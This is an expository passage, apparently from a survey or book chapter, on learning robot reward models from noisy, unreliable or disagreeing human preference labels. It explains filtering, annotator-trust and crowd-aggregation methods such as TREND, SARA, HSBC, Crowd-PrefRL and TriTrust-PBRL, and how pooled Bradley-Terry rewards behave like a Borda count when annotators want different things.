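A filter that relies on one reward model can reinforce that model's mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models that start from different random weights and receive the labels in different orders. From each batch, each model selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss for another model to train on. Model 1 selects for model 2, model 2 for model 3, and model 3 for model 1. A label that fits one model's mistake can therefore reinforce that mistake only if a different model selects it.

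TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The policy starts by imitating them and continues to do so throughout training, so part of what it learns doesn't depend on the labels.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three simulated robot-arm tasks (pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering), with 20% to 40% of labels flipped and five runs per setting. With 40% flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task. On the button task, PEBBLE failed completely at that error rate. The three models without a demonstration reached about 40% success, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. PEBBLE and RIME did much worse than TREND even with the same demonstrations.

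On Hammer, with 40% of labels wrong, about 80% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. The filter keeps 60 of every 100 labels, so it removed about 28 of the 40 wrong labels and about 12 of the 60 correct ones. Because that share is fixed, the filter discards more correct labels when annotators are better. If only 20 labels in 100 are wrong, it must discard at least 20 of the 80 correct ones. Huang and colleagues suggest matching the share to the estimated proportion of correct labels, which someone running a crowd would first have to measure.

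The tests of TREND used no human labels, but some used labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash, a model that reads images and text. On the drawer task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for a learner that accepted every label and 40% for the same learner with one demonstration. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong and TREND struggled too.

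### Weakening errors without finding them

Some methods limit the damage from wrong labels without identifying them. Mixing corrupted preferences (MCP), a 2025 method by Heo, Lee and colleagues, creates extra training examples by blending labelled pairs. For example, blending 70% of a comparison labelled 1 with 30% of one labelled 0 gives a new example labelled 0.7. Training on blends pushes the network's predictions to change gradually between examples, which makes a single wrong label harder to memorise. Xie, Zhang and colleagues object in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) that blending also spreads wrong labels into new examples, although their experiments do not include MCP.

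*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats wrong labels as rare outliers. Its method can be written as adding a separate correction δ to each comparison's reward gap, with a penalty of λ|δ| that keeps most corrections at zero. A surprising label can then be fitted by changing its correction instead of the reward. For any label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap is at most λ in size, whereas it can approach 1 in the plain Bradley-Terry model.

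Rajaram and colleagues give up comparing the two clips in a pair. Their method, SARA, puts all the clips that annotators preferred in one set and all the clips they rejected in another, and then learns what distinguishes the sets:

1. A network turns each clip into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it.
2. The algorithm splits each set at random into two halves, and a second network summarises each half as a single vector.
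3. Training pulls the summaries of the two preferred halves together and pushes them away from those of the rejected halves. The split changes on every pass through the data.
4. After training, the whole preferred set gets one fixed summary. The robot's reward at each step is the cosine similarity between its behaviour so far and that summary, a number between −1 and 1 that is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions.

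A bad clip that ends up in the preferred set has little in common with the rest, so it barely changes the summary. However, SARA does not use information about which clip beat which, so a poor clip that beat a worse one counts as preferred, just like an excellent clip that beat a good one.

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA offline on human labels with added flips, using four sets of recordings of walking robots and two of a robot arm in a kitchen. Averaged over the six sets, Preference Transformer, which has no defence against errors, scored 77 with no added flips, 77 with 10%, 67 with 20% and 61 with 40%. SARA scored 78 with 0%, 10% and 20% added flips, and 71 with 40%. It also recovered the reward itself more accurately. On the Walker recordings where 20% added flips cut Preference Transformer's correlation with the benchmark reward to 0.11, SARA's was 0.81.

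SARA did not score highest in every setting. On Hopper recordings with expert behaviour and no added flips, it scored 80 while another method scored 108, and on one kitchen set with 40% flips it did worse than Preference Transformer. Rajaram and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage across 24 settings, but these are not independent tests because they come from six sets of recordings, each used at four error rates. Experts labelled the walking tasks, and the added errors were random.

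### Cutting only when a batch agrees

Xie and colleagues' method, hypothesis space batch cutting (HSBC), starts from a large space of possible reward functions and removes those that conflict with the labels. It counts votes over a batch of labels so that a single wrong label doesn't permanently eliminate the correct function. Each candidate gets one vote for every label it agrees with, and is kept if it has at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down, where N is the number of labels in the batch and γ is the share of wrong labels the method allows for. With ten labels and γ = 0.2, a candidate needs eight votes.

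Nobody can list every possible neural network, so in practice HSBC searches for 16 that pass all the votes so far. People compare pairs on which these networks disagree, and the robot plans its movements using the networks' average reward.

The tests covered six simulated tasks, including a robot hand turning a cube and a four-legged robot standing up on its hind legs. A program supplied all the labels. On Walker, HSBC scored 459 with correct labels and 417 with 30% of them flipped, while a baseline with PEBBLE's reward learning fell from 444 to 277. On a task where a cart must swing a pole upright, HSBC fell from 138 to 111 and the baseline from 143 to 43.

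Xie and colleagues prove that the correct reward function is never discarded if no batch contains more errors than γ allows. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) also seeks provable guarantees, but for fixed recordings in which someone may have corrupted a share of the comparisons on purpose. In Xie and colleagues' main experiments, γ equalled the true error rate and the program apparently flipped a fixed share of each batch, so the condition held by design. Real errors are less evenly spread. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches of ten contain more than two errors, and the chance that ten batches all stay within that limit is about 2%. A larger γ gives some protection. On Walker with 20% errors, setting γ to 0.3 made little difference to the result, but setting it to 0 did serious harm.

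The guarantee depends only on the number of errors, so it holds even when they follow a pattern, but it doesn't ensure that every wrong reward function is discarded. Suppose two clips in every batch hide the gripper and annotators always misjudge them. The correct reward function gets eight votes out of ten, and one that makes the same mistake as the annotators gets all ten. Both are kept, and more labels of the same kind will never rule out the wrong one.

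### When the reward model is wrong and the label is right

A filter based on surprise relies on the reward model being more reliable than the label. Suppose that A is better but the model scores B higher by 2. A correct label then has a surprise of 2.13 and a wrong one 0.13. With a threshold of 0.97, RIME discards a correct label and trains on a wrong one. Without the filter, the correct label would have had a large effect because it was surprising. If the mistaken gap grows past 6.9, RIME flips correct labels, which then reinforce the mistake.

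The risk is greatest early in training. Cheng and colleagues replaced RIME's moving threshold with fixed ones on Walker, with 30% of labels wrong. The return was 256 with a threshold of 0.9 and 468 with 1.1, compared with 741 for the moving threshold, which ended up between the two at 0.97. The most likely explanation is that the moving threshold let in more labels at the start. Fixed thresholds of 0.9 or lower did worse than PEBBLE with no filter. On Button Press, RIME's threshold settled at 0.71, so it kept a label only if the model assigned the recorded choice a probability of at least 49%, and almost all the labels it kept by then matched the model's own predictions.

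Rare behaviour creates a similar problem. When a robot arm that has only ever pushed a block lifts it for the first time, the reward model has been trained on hardly any labels about lifting. A correct label in favour of the lift may be as far from the model's prediction as an accidental one, yet the model can learn far more from it than from another label about pushing. Cheng and colleagues tried raising the threshold only for pairs on which several reward models disagreed, which should protect such labels. This did worse on Walker than raising it for all labels, perhaps because the models disagreed strongly about each new set of clips and the filter then accepted too many of the new labels.

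Discarding surprising labels has helped much less with real labels than in simulation. Rajaram and colleagues added the rule that drops up to 30% of labels to Preference Transformer. Across their 24 settings, the average score rose by only 0.6 points. On Hopper recordings with expert behaviour and no added flips, the score fell from 90 to 71, although the runs varied too much to be sure that the rule caused the drop. They also tried SARA on the Adroit tasks, which include the pen labels that Yang and colleagues found to contradict the benchmark more than half the time. All the methods did about equally well there, and scores varied widely between runs.

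Errors that follow a pattern can defeat a filter altogether, as Li and colleagues found when RIME fell behind PEBBLE on Cheetah. One response is to avoid questions that are likely to produce errors. *SPEAR* (2026), which gets its labels from a vision-language model, predicts whether the labeller will be able to tell two clips apart and combines this with an estimate of how much the answer would improve the reward model. This can prevent guesses about clips that look alike, but not confident mistakes about clips that look different.

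Methods that assess labels one at a time also ignore evidence about who gave them. An annotator who never looks at the clips will agree with the reward model about half the time by chance. A filter removes many of the answers that disagree with the model and keeps the rest, although the disagreements are a good reason to doubt all of that annotator's answers. An annotator who consistently answers in reverse is worse for a filter, but could be as informative as a reliable one if the learner could identify whose answers to flip. In simulations where one annotator in four did this, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) got better results than RIME and MCP by tracking who gave each label.

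## Can a learner work out which annotators to trust?

When several people answer the same comparison, the simplest way to combine their answers is a majority vote, which treats everyone as equally reliable. Suppose three annotators make mistakes independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. All three are right 32.4% of the time, the best annotator and exactly one of the others are right 43.2% of the time, and only the two weaker ones are right 3.6% of the time. The majority is therefore right 79% of the time, less often than the best annotator alone.

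A vote does better if it weights each answer by ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds that an annotator with accuracy p is right. If errors are independent and A and B are equally likely to be better, no other rule is right more often. The weight is 2.20 for an accuracy of 90% but only 0.41 for 60%. The two weaker annotators have a combined weight of 0.81, so the best one always prevails and the result is right 90% of the time. It would take six agreeing annotators with 60% accuracy to outweigh the best one.

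An annotator's vote gets zero weight if their accuracy is 50%, and negative weight if it is lower. If someone is right only 10% of the time, their vote for A is strong evidence for B. But a learner isn't given anyone's accuracy, or a list of correct answers to measure it with.

### Reliability without an answer key

Agreement between annotators can stand in for the missing answers. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Write m = 2p − 1 for an annotator's margin over guessing, and c for twice the agreement rate minus 1. The formula then becomes c₁₂ = m₁m₂. Three annotators give three such equations, and solving them gives

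m₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

In the example, the best annotator agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The values of c are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. This gives m₁² = 0.64 and m₁ = 0.8, so the best annotator's accuracy is 90%, calculated without knowing any of the correct answers.

The square root could also be −0.8. Annotators who are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as the original three. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that choosing the sign requires outside information, such as knowing that one particular annotator is right more than half the time.

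Weak annotators are also hard to measure. With 100 shared comparisons, an agreement rate has a standard error of five percentage points, and it takes about 2,500 to distinguish 52% from 50%. Worse, the method assumes that annotators make their errors independently. If the two 60% annotators always gave the same answer, they would agree 100% of the time, and the formula would rate them as perfect and the best annotator as 58% accurate. This can happen even if annotators don't copy each other, for example when a camera angle misleads most of the crowd in the same way and so makes them look reliable.

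The classic algorithm for larger crowds, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, alternates between answers and annotators:

1. Start with provisional answers, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
3. Recompute the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

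The full version estimates an annotator's accuracy separately for each correct answer, so it can also detect someone who favours the clip on the left. It can converge on a poor solution if the provisional answers are bad.

Ibrahim and colleagues report results on three sets of real labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Compared with majority voting, the Dawid-Skene algorithm cut the error rate from 35% to 30% on a text retrieval task, from 21% to 12% on a set called Bluebird, and from 10% to 7% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. But one simpler method, designed for crowds in which everyone labels every item, did worse than majority voting on all three, with error rates of 43%, 28% and 49%. The results are encouraging, but the tasks had fixed correct answers and none involved a robot.

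### Crowd-PrefRL: a weighted vote on every comparison

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) brought this idea to robot training in *Crowd-PrefRL*. Every annotator answers every comparison, and the system combines the answers into one label before it trains the reward model. It gets the weights from the spectral meta-learner, a method that Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*:

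1. Record each answer as +1 for A and −1 for B.
2. Compute the covariance between every pair of annotators, which measures how far their answers move together.
3. Take the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, a list with one number per annotator. If A and B are right equally often and errors are independent, the covariance between two annotators is m₁m₂, so in a large crowd the numbers in the list are roughly proportional to the margins.
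4. Use these numbers as weights. The label is A if the weighted sum of the answers is positive and B if it is negative.

These weights can be poor when there are very few annotators. The diagonal of the matrix holds each annotator's own variance, which is 1. For the three annotators at the start of this section, that is much larger than the covariances of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Their weights would be in the ratio of about 1.3 to 1 to 1, so the two weaker annotators could still outvote the best one. With more annotators, the covariances add up and the variances matter less.

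Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 annotators), with most individual error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted labels were more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, mostly by no more than four percentage points. They also beat the best individual annotator in nearly every crowd. The advantage grew as the annotators became more unequal.

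To see whether a few percentage points affect the robot's performance, they trained PrefPPO with two crowds of 15 on Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah. They chose one crowd because weighting had improved its labels by about four points, and the other because weighting had made little difference. With the first crowd, weighted labels led to higher returns than the majority vote on all three tasks, and on Walker and Quadruped the robot did nearly as well as with perfect labels. With the second crowd, the two methods' returns were closer. Each result averages six of ten runs, leaving out the best two and the worst two, so the results are weak evidence of how often training fails.

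The weights can also reveal a group with a different aim. In a simulation with Hopper, 11 annotators preferred clips in which the robot ran forward faster and four preferred clips in which it jumped higher. After 25,000 steps of training, the majority had positive weights and the minority had negative ones. By 100,000 steps, the robot had learned to do both, so the groups no longer had reason to disagree about the clips and their weights were indistinguishable. A negative weight may therefore mean that an annotator is wrong or that they want something else, and annotators can have different aims even when none has a negative weight.

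The main practical obstacle is that every annotator must answer every comparison, so 1,000 comparisons require 15,000 answers from a crowd of 15. Chhan and colleagues leave to future work the case where each annotator answers only some comparisons, as well as tests with real people.

### Annotators inside the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model can be used to assess annotators who never answer the same question. If the model has learned from other people's labels that an upright walker is better than a fallen one, its predictions can be used to check a new annotator's labels on clips that nobody else has seen. Researchers have done this by giving each annotator k an extra parameter in the Bradley-Terry formula, in one of two forms. Without that parameter, the probability of choosing A is σ(d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and d is the reward gap in favour of A.

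The Crowd-BT model, which dates from 2013, uses the probability q that the annotator reports the answer the plain model would have produced:

P = q σ(d) + (1 − q) σ(−d)

This is the earlier formula for random flips, with q = 1 − ε and a separate q for each person. The 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues in effect set q to 0.95 for everybody.

The alternative is a trust coefficient α that multiplies the reward gap:

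P = σ(αd)

A coefficient of 1 gives the plain model, 0 gives random answers, and a negative value means the annotator tends to prefer the worse clip. The table compares the two forms.

| Reward gap in favour of A | Chance of choosing A, q = 0.8 | Chance of choosing A, α = 0.5 | Chance of choosing A, q = 0.2 | Chance of choosing A, α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 62% | 36% | 38% |
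| 2 | 73% | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 92% | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 80% | 99.3% | 20% | 0.7% |

The two forms are almost the same on close pairs but differ on obvious ones. An annotator with q = 0.8 gets a fifth of the obvious pairs wrong, like someone who often answers without looking. An annotator with α = 0.5 has trouble seeing small differences but hardly ever misses a large one. Real annotators probably make both kinds of error. A learner that uses α will underestimate the reliability of someone who sees well but sometimes presses the wrong key, because a few errors on obvious pairs sharply lower its estimate of α.

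### Deep Crowd-BT: a reliability for every label

One number per person is a crude summary, and a crowd worker may not answer enough questions to estimate even that. *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) addresses both problems. Its method, Deep Crowd-BT, keeps the formula with q but uses a second neural network to estimate a separate q for every label. This network's inputs are who gave the label, how other people answered the same comparison, and how strongly the reward model currently favours one clip over the other.

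Training begins by treating every label as correct, so that the reward model learns something before it is used to help assess the annotators. The algorithm then alternates between several updates to the reward model and several to the reliability network.

Zhang and Kashima tested the method on recordings of four Atari games, with 2,500 simulated annotators per game. The annotators were right 70% of the time on average, and each answered at most 20 comparisons. With so few answers, an estimate of one person's accuracy has a standard error of about ten percentage points even if the correct answers are known. Up to ten annotators answered each comparison, so the network could also use other annotators' answers to the same comparison.

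Deep Crowd-BT led to the best final scores on Seaquest and Enduro. On Breakout and BeamRider, policies trained on majority-vote labels ended up about as good, but took longer to get there. On BeamRider, policies trained on all the labels without correction also ended up about as good. When Zhang and Kashima removed all information except the annotator's identity, the score on Breakout rose slightly above that of the full method, but the score on Seaquest fell a long way. They repeated each experiment only three times, so it isn't clear that the more elaborate network is worth having. Using the reward model's own prediction to assess a label is also risky, because a mistaken model can cause the method to discount the labels that would correct it, much as can happen with RIME.

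### TriTrust-PBRL: trust, ignore or flip

Hosseini and colleagues use the signed coefficient α in a method called TriTrust-PBRL, which runs on top of PEBBLE. It needs to know only which annotator gave each label. The loss for a label y from annotator k is the usual cross-entropy with the new probability:

loss = −y log σ(α_k d) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(α_k d))

The reward model and the trust coefficients train together on this loss. For one label, the gradient with respect to trust is

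(σ(α_k d) − y) × d

Gradient descent moves α_k against the gradient. Suppose the model's reward for A is 2 higher than for B, and the annotator's trust is zero. A label for A gives a gradient of (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so trust rises, while a label for B gives +1, so trust falls by the same amount. Trust therefore drifts upwards for an annotator who usually agrees with the model and below zero for one who usually contradicts it. Once trust is negative, it reverses the annotator's labels, so a vote for B raises the reward of A.

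If an annotator answers at random, the gradients from A and B labels cancel out on average when trust is zero. If chance raises that person's trust to 0.5, a label for A gives a gradient of −0.54 and a label for B gives +1.46. The average is positive, so trust falls back towards zero. Multiplying by d also means that labels on close pairs hardly affect trust, which is sensible because reliable people get those wrong too.

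Training on this loss directly worked poorly, and Hosseini and colleagues made three changes:

- Fixed scale. Doubling all the trust coefficients and halving all the rewards changes nothing in the formula, so the coefficients can grow without limit. The method passes each α_k through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and then divides by the largest absolute value in the crowd. Everyone starts at 0.01, which becomes 1 after the division, so the first update treats all labels equally.
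- Extra weight on trusted annotators. The method multiplies each label's loss by a weight proportional to the size of the annotator's coefficient, ignoring its sign. Someone with half the trust of another annotator then has roughly a quarter of the influence on the reward, so random annotators lose their influence sooner. Reversed annotators keep theirs.
- Separate updates. One loss trains the reward model while holding trust fixed, and another trains trust while holding the reward gaps fixed. Without this separation, the algorithm could reduce its loss by taking weight away from anyone whose labels it fitted badly, even if they had simply judged harder pairs.

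In a test on Walker with two reliable annotators, two random ones and one who gave reversed labels, the complete method reached a return of about 950. Without the extra weighting, it levelled off at about 550 because the random annotators' labels kept influencing the reward model.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried q in place of α on the same reward model. This version learned more slowly, reached about 850 and fell to about 700 near the end. However, the simulated annotators chose their answers with a scaled Bradley-Terry formula, which is what α assumes. With annotators who make careless mistakes on obvious pairs, q might work better.

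### Two mirror-image solutions

The formula depends only on the product of trust and reward gap. Negating every reward R and every trust coefficient α leaves each product unchanged, so the probability of every label stays the same. The two solutions fit the labels equally well, and more data of the same kind can't separate them. In the other form of the model, replacing every q with 1 − q has the same effect as negating every α. A robot trained on the negated reward would learn to do the opposite of the task, and the learner would trust the wrong annotators.

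Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity through their choice of starting values. The reward model initially gives every clip the same reward, and all annotators start with the same positive trust, so the first updates count every annotator's preferences equally. If reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones, these updates start moving the reward model in the right direction. The reliable annotators then gain trust because they agree with the model, and the gap in trust between the two groups widens.

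To test this without a robot, they generated 500 artificial trajectories with known rewards and had four simulated annotators label 256 pairs each, with no pair labeled by more than one annotator. They counted the direction as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one, and repeated each test 200 times. For comparison, they ran tests starting from a reward model with large random rewards.

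| Simulated crowd | Correct direction, starting from equal rewards | Correct direction, starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

A randomly initialised reward model scores some clips higher than others before it is trained on any labels, and the learner then trusts whichever annotators happen to agree with those scores. Starting with equal rewards removes this bias, so the result depends entirely on the annotators. The initial rewards don't have to be exactly equal. When reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, differences as large as those in an ordinary untrained network still gave the correct direction at least 92% of the time.

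Hosseini and colleagues tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and reversed annotators in crowds of ten. The method found the correct direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, about half the time when the numbers were equal, and hardly ever when there were fewer reliable annotators than reversed ones. Reliable annotators don't need to be a majority of the crowd, since the random annotators' answers mostly cancel out. In a real crowd, where a few people often give most of the answers, the number of labels from each side may matter more than the number of people.

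The method also worked for less extreme annotators. When the reversed annotator had a weaker tendency to prefer the worse clip, the learned trust was proportionally less negative. An annotator who gave reversed answers half the time and reliable answers the other half received a trust near zero.

An outside check would remove the dependence on who is in the crowd. Suppose the designer answers 11 comparisons, and the correct reward model has an 80% chance of agreeing with each answer. Choosing whichever of the two mirror-image models agrees with more of the answers would then give the right one about 99% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues mention such checks only as future work.

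They also prove that the labels determine the rewards and the trust coefficients, except for the choice of sign and an added constant. The proof requires that comparisons link all the trajectories and that annotators share some comparisons. Their robot experiments don't meet the second condition, because each annotator labels a separate set of pairs. In those experiments, only the shared reward model connects one annotator's labels with another's, and how well it does so depends on how similar the clips are.

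### What the robots learned

The robot experiments used simulated annotators, each giving reliable, random or reversed feedback throughout training. On three tasks, Hosseini and colleagues used a crowd of four annotators and averaged the results over ten runs. Two of these tasks come from MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The third, Cheetah, comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that also includes Walker and Quadruped.

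With three reliable annotators and one who gave reversed answers, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the benchmark's own reward. PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero, and RIME reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high success rate at opening a door, where PEBBLE did much worse. On Cheetah, its return was about 800, compared with 570 for RIME, the best alternative. When the fourth annotator answered at random instead of in reverse, all the methods learned and the differences between them were smaller.

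Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP don't target annotators who consistently give reversed labels, which put the two methods at a disadvantage in the harder test. A person might swap the two response keys or misread the instructions as asking for the worse clip, but none of these studies measures how common such annotators are in real crowds.

The Walker experiments varied the mixture of five annotators and the number of comparisons, with five runs for each setting. With two reliable, two random and one reversed annotator, the return after 500 comparisons was 533, compared with 263 for two reliable and three random annotators. Replacing a random annotator with a reversed one helped in three of the four mixtures where the two could be compared, and the difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. The benefit of a reversed annotator fits the earlier (1 − 2ε)² rule for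 the information in a label, which gives the same value at ε = 1 as at ε = 0.

### People who are good judges of some things

Someone may be good at judging whether a robot walks smoothly but poor at judging whether it grips a cup securely, and a single coefficient can't represent that difference. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) call this *The Expertise Problem* and write the annotator's rationality as a function of the two clips, β(A, B), which plays the same role as α but changes from question to question.

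Four simulated annotators, each most reliable on a different range of behaviour, provided the labels used to train PEBBLE. In one condition, the system sent each comparison to a random annotator, and in the others it chose the annotator most reliable on that comparison. The system's method of choosing pairs also varied. The returns below are averages of five runs.

| Who answers | Which pairs | Cartpole (balancing a pole) | Walker |
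|---|---|---|---|
| Random annotator | Reward models disagree | 396 | 259 |
| Best annotator for the pair | Reward models disagree | 756 | 890 |
| Best annotator for the pair | Clips are similar | 580 | 950 |
| Best annotator for the pair | Mixture of both | 794 | 939 |

Sending each question to the right annotator made a much larger difference than choosing which clips to pair, although the Cartpole results varied so much between runs that only the first row clearly stands out. Pairing similar clips can help because nobody may be able to compare two clips from different annotators' areas of expertise well. With real people, similar pairs could backfire, since Hejna and Sadigh found that participants often couldn't tell similar clips apart.

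These results are an upper limit on what a practical system could achieve, because the simulation used each annotator's true reliability. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that estimating reliability from the answers looked difficult in preliminary work. A 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues attempts this. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, the method learns the reward and each annotator's expertise together from a fixed dataset, and lets expertise vary with the situation. It doesn't allow negative expertise, so it can give less weight to an annotator whose answers are reversed but can't make use of those answers. It also relies on a small set of trusted labels to choose which version of the trained model to keep. That study used single-step decisions, whereas a robot's actions affect the situations it faces next.

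The more finely a model divides expertise, the fewer labels it has for each estimate. If a worker answers 20 comparisons spread evenly over four kinds of behaviour, each kind gets five. A learner can only make up for the shortage by assuming that workers resemble one another or that expertise changes gradually between similar clips.

### Choosing whom to ask

Once a system has some idea of who is reliable, it can use that knowledge to choose whom to ask as well as to interpret the answers. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) chooses, at each step, the person whose answer should improve the reward estimate most, who isn't always the most accurate person available.

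Kaufmann and colleagues value some inconsistency because errors show how far apart two clips are. Suppose one pair of clips has a reward gap of 1 and another a gap of 3. An annotator with β = 50 picks the better clip almost every time in both pairs. An annotator with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time in the first pair and 82% in the second, so repeated answers reveal the size of the gap. The size matters when a robot has to choose between a guaranteed small improvement and an uncertain large one.

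Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) build on this in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. At each step, their system either acts or chooses a teacher and asks a question. It tracks the probability of every possible set of rewards and plans several steps ahead, weighing the value of an answer against its cost and the time lost by not acting.

They tested it on recommending research papers, with three simulated professors whose β values were 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 versions of the problem with 25 runs each, the system earned more when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. With a random professor, it usually failed to find the best recommendation. Simpler systems that explored for a fixed period and always asked the same professor did find it, but wasted more time.

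The benefit of noisy teachers is hard to see in this example. With β = 0.01, a professor picks the better item 50.2% of the time when the gap is 1 and 50.7% of the time when it is 3. Telling those rates apart takes about 40,000 answers, but the experiment lasted only 1,000 steps, so most of the advantage probably came from avoiding the professor who answered at random.

The main experiments also gave the system each professor's β in advance, although Freedman and colleagues describe a way to estimate it from answers. The system had only three kinds of paper to evaluate, so it could update its probabilities exactly, which is impossible for a neural reward model. Every professor also replied immediately, whereas the best annotator in an online crowd may be unavailable.

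## What if annotators disagree because they want different things?

Methods that estimate annotator reliability assume that every comparison has one correct answer and that annotators differ only in how often they find it. Suppose instead that a robot can hand someone a cup with a fast, medium or gentle motion, and that 55% of annotators rank fast first, medium second and gentle last. The other 45% rank medium first, gentle second and fast last. Nobody makes mistakes, and anyone who sees the same pair again gives the same answer.

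This disagreement isn't label noise, because annotators would give the same answers after a careful second look. Collecting more labels only measures the 55:45 split more precisely. No single reward fits everyone, because giving fast a higher reward than medium contradicts 45% of the annotators, and giving medium the higher reward contradicts the other 55%.

### How a pooled reward picks a winner

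Suppose the system shows each pair equally often. Fast wins 55% of its comparisons against each of the other two motions. Medium wins 45% against fast and 100% against gentle, an average of 72.5%. Gentle wins 45% against fast and none against medium, an average of 22.5%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives gentle a reward of 0, fast 0.99 and medium 1.52. The robot therefore learns the medium motion, although a majority prefers the fast one.

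| Comparison | Share of annotators choosing the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or medium | 55% | 37% |
| Fast or gentle | 55% | 73% |
| Medium or gentle | 100% | 82% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's aims. When hidden context is present and all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry model ranks behaviours by their average win rate, which is a long-established voting rule called the Borda count. Training stops changing the rewards once each behaviour's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A behaviour with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so the order of the rewards matches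 the order of the win rates.

Medium may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the result also depends on which pairs the system shows, even with unlimited data. If it shows fast against medium more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, fast gets the highest reward. This could easily happen in online learning. Once the robot rarely moves gently, most comparisons are between fast and medium, and the winner changes even though the annotators' preferences haven't. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible responses from a language model, in which raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two wins.

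The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% falsely said they preferred gentle to medium, the average win rates would be 55% for fast, 50% for gentle and 45% for medium, so they would get the fast robot they want. Paid annotators have little reason to do this because they will never use the robot, but its future users might.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose the larger group values fast at 2, medium at 1 and gentle at 0. If the smaller group values medium at 1, gentle at 0.5 and fast at 0, fast has the highest average value, 1.1 against 1.0 for medium. If the smaller group finds fast motions frightening and values medium at 10, gentle at 9 and fast at 0, medium has the highest average, 5.05 against 1.1 for fast. People give the same answers in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always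 recover the order of the average values from such data, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who answer with some randomness, as long as the labels are anonymous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, pooling annotators' answers still ranks behaviours by how much annotators like them on average, provided individual tastes vary independently from one behaviour to the next and with the same spread for each. A group that dislikes all fast motions breaks the independence assumption.

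### A minority can look like bad annotators

Suppose that TriTrust-PBRL, the signed-trust method by Hosseini and colleagues, has learned the larger group's order, with rewards of 2 for fast, 1 for medium and 0 for gentle. Someone from the smaller group contradicts these rewards on both comparisons that involve fast but agrees that medium is better than gentle. The trust coefficient that best fits those three answers is about −0.76, so the learner reverses all of that person's labels. It then counts their objections to fast motions as evidence for fast motions, and it also reverses their preference for medium over gentle, which the whole crowd shares.

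Repeating some questions would help to separate unreliable answers from differences in what annotators want. Annotators who change their answers are probably guessing or finding the clips hard to judge. Those who answer consistently but disagree with everyone else may want something different, but they may also have misread the instructions, so somebody has to ask them.

Anonymous pairwise comparisons sometimes can't show that annotators fall into groups with different preferences. If half the crowd ranks the motions fast, medium, gentle and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair splits 50:50, just as it would if everyone guessed. Asking people to rank all three motions at once would expose the difference, because only two of the six possible orders would appear. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*,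 also argue for using more than two options at a time when training language models.

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, applied this idea to a robot. Their method learns several reward functions and the share of answers that comes from each, without knowing who gave which answer. In theory, rankings of six clips are enough to separate two groups, and rankings of eight clips are enough to separate six groups. In simulations with pairs of experts who had different rewards, a two-reward model's error fell as answers came in, but a single-reward model's error did not.

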